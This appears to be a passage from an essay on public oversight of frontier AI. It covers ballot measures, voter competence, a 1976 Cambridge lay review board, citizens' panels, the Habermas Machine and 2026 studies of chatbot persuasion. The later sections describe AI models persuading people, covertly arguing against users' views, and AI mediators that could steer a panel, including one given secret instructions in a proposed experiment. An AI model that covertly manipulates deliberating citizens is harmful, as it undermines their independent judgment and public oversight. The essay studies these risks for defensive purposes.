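Some of the measures gave voters a lasting say. A few require officials to get public approval before a project goes ahead. One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Americans outside government gained no comparable say over frontier models in 2026. Data centres are easier to control by vote because residents can see them and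 towns decide what gets built on their land, whereas a frontier model reaches every town at once and officials review it in secret.

### How well voters judge governments

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters are poor judges of governments. In their account, most people choose a party because of the groups they belong to and then adopt its opinions. Those who do judge the government's record reward income growth in the months before an election, mostly ignore earlier years, and blame the government for things it cannot control. Achen and Bartels estimated that 2.8 million Americans voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. Their most famous example is Woodrow Wilson's loss of votes in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916, after sharks had killed four people there that summer.

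The shark example has not held up well. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) used data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county election results from 1872 to 2012, and found little systematic evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect also shrank when they changed the statistical assumptions. Achen and Bartels defended their result. Other critics question whether punishing a government after a disaster is irrational. Scott Ashworth and his co-authors pointed out that voters can learn from a flood how well the government had prepared for one, so sensible voters could react to floods even though they know the government did not cause them.

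A 2009 study by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra is more worrying for AI oversight. They compared American spending on disaster relief and disaster preparation with later election results. Voters rewarded presidents for relief but not for preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. An AI regulator's best work is also preparation. If it stops a dangerous model, people notice the missing product but not the attack that was prevented. Politicians therefore have reason to neglect testing until something goes wrong and then do something drastic, as Bostrom and Winter and Bullock fear.

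Elections can be useful even if voters judge badly, because a party that expects to lose power at some point has a reason to consider how its opponents would use any power it creates. This check depends on regular changes of government, and it would matter more if people lost their leverage as workers and taxpayers because of AI. It is weakest just after a law passes, since the next election may be years away. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect voters to judge in 2028 whether politicians did anything about AI.

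### A town judges a risky technology

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes from one organism into another. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings where scientists argued on both sides. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and it later extended the halt.

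The city manager then appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked in the field. A heating-oil dealer chaired it, and the others included a doctor, a nun who worked in a hospital, and a structural engineer. They met for more than 100 hours over about four months, questioned scientists from both sides, and held a mock trial in which the two sides cross-examined each other.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than those of the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency that funded most of it. The federal guidelines applied only to laboratories that took federal money, and the board wanted them to cover every laboratory in the city. It also wanted extra safety tests, community members on each institution's safety committee, and a city committee to oversee the work. The board argued in its report that such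 decisions "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". In February the council enacted the recommendations, the first American legislation on recombinant DNA.

The board set the goals, and the committee it proposed handled the continuing supervision. A successor to that committee still reviews laboratories in Cambridge, which became one of the world's centres of biotechnology. The early fears mostly turned out to be exaggerated, which the board could not have known, so its decision looks good in hindsight.

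The board had several advantages that a panel on frontier AI would lack. The experiments were not secret, and scientists were willing to disagree in public. The council could turn the board's advice into law. Researchers had stopped the riskier work for about seven months while the residents learned the subject. The controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so lay people could not have reviewed them in the same way while they were in force. They could have written the criteria for the controls beforehand or examined the decision afterwards.

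### Panels on AI

A citizens' panel is a group chosen by lot, usually with quotas for age, sex and region, that hears experts, discusses an issue and makes recommendations. The most useful example for technology law comes from Taiwan, where in March 2024 the government texted 200,000 random numbers and picked 447 people to discuss online scams, many of which used AI-made videos of celebrities. They met online in groups of about ten, moderated by software. They wanted platforms to be liable for fraudulent advertisements, and that summer the legislature passed a law with such obligations.

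A panel in Belgium that spring had much less effect. The government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to discuss AI in Europe, but negotiators had settled the main text of the EU's AI Act the previous December.

Companies have often supported more recent exercises. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, backed by companies including Meta and Microsoft, gathered about 500 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks, but for medical and financial matters they wanted safeguards, such as a person approving an action before the agent takes it. This is sensible advice for product designers, but no government had asked for it and no law obliged the companies to follow it.

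A government may promise to listen to citizens and still not act on their advice. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron told 150 randomly chosen French citizens that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter", but he then dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland's parliament took up a citizens' assembly's recommendations on abortion, and a 2018 referendum changed the constitution. The outcome depended on whether politicians had a reason to act on the advice. A panel on AI would have more influence if the law required the regulator to reply to each recommendation in writing within a set time.

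Surveys suggest such a panel would support strong powers. A British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2025, found that nearly nine in ten people thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. That goal is clear, but setting it is the easy part. Officials would have said they were doing exactly this when they shut off Fable 5 in June 2026.

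### Software that drafts a common position

Panels are slow and expensive, and confident speakers can dominate them. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system in *Science* that was meant to help. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion among equals gives political decisions their legitimacy.

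The system works in rounds. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts a set of statements that the group might endorse. Another model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. A voting rule then compares the drafts in pairs, using the predicted rankings, and picks a winner. The participants read the winning statement and write criticisms of it, which the system uses to draft a revision. They then vote on the final text.

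More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were other participants, paid a bonus for doing well, so the result does not show that the system can beat a professional. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion, equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided issue. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. The revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority, although support for the majority's position also grew. The researchers got similar results with a sample of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

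These gains are useful but small. The participants relied on what they already knew, the system did not check facts, and nobody gave the groups evidence that could have changed their minds. Five people could therefore agree on a statement about an AI model's risks that is based on a mistake.

Later work has tested parts of the idea on other problems. Soham De, Bakker and colleagues had a language model combine several users' proposed Community Notes on a misleading post into one note, and readers preferred the result to the best existing note 75 percent of the time. In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, used software to consult a much larger group. Residents of the surrounding county posted ideas for its future online and voted on one another's, and AI tools from Google sorted them. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes, and over 2,000 of the ideas had at least 80 percent support.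 Participants chose themselves, however, so an organised group could have skewed the results. All of these trials were about finding common ground, and none involved judging whether an official had used a power properly.

### Persuasion by chatbot

If software drafts what a group agrees on, whoever controls the software may be able to steer the group. Two experiments published in 2026 give very different impressions of how easy this would be.

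*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations each. The canvassers moved people's opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more. The AI had also beaten elite competitive debaters, and in a further study it was nearly three times as good as canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. Typing probably put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since they usually work face to face. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with almost 77,000 people, found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

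In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Yamil Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinion by 21 points.

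The results may differ because people who sit down to discuss an issue pay attention to the arguments, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is not thinking about economic policy, and the topic may rarely come up. If so, secret nudging through everyday chatbots is a smaller threat to elections than many people feared, though even a one-point shift could decide a close race if it carried over into votes. The Cato Institute also found no sign that AI disinformation disrupted the midterms. But its evidence is that nobody noticed a serious problem, and influence as subtle as the kind Velez and his co-authors tested would also go unnoticed.

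Citizens' panels are more exposed to AI persuasion because their members spend hours paying close attention to one subject, and AI persuaded people most under that condition. A regulator or AI company that supplied both the subject and the software could push a panel towards approving its decisions. The organisers could reduce this risk by using AI mediators from several suppliers, publishing each one's instructions, and letting the losing side see every draft. They could also have some groups deliberate without AI and compare the conclusions.

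### Could lay people catch a misused power?

Public participation works most reliably as a way to remove officials, which elections do even when voters judge poorly. Panels and ballot measures can set goals if a government commits to responding. Supervising how officials use a power also requires the public to know what they did and why. A panel reviewing the Fable 5 order in July 2026 would have had neither the letter nor any test results, so even a very capable one could hardly have judged whether the order was justified.

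National security makes full publication difficult, but American courts already let ordinary people decide cases involving classified information. Jurors in espionage trials need no security clearance. Under a 1980 law, a judge can replace classified documents with summaries if the defendant can still make a fair defence. A panel of lay people could review restrictions on AI models in the same way, a month or two after they are imposed, with a judge or inspector general checking that the summaries are honest.

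Nobody has tested whether such a panel would spot abuse, but an experiment could do so fairly cheaply. Researchers would write realistic files on model restrictions, some with good evidence of danger and some in which officials had punished a company without any. Half of the panels would see only the official announcement, and the other half would also see a summary of the file. If panels with only the announcement caught half of the abuses, which is no better than guessing, and panels with the summary caught three quarters, about 58 panels of each sort would usually be enough to detect the difference. At ten people per panel, that is about 1,160 participants, far fewer than in the Habermas Machine experiments. A second version could give some panels an AI mediator with secret instructions to defend the officials, to test whether the summary protects people from the mediator's influence.
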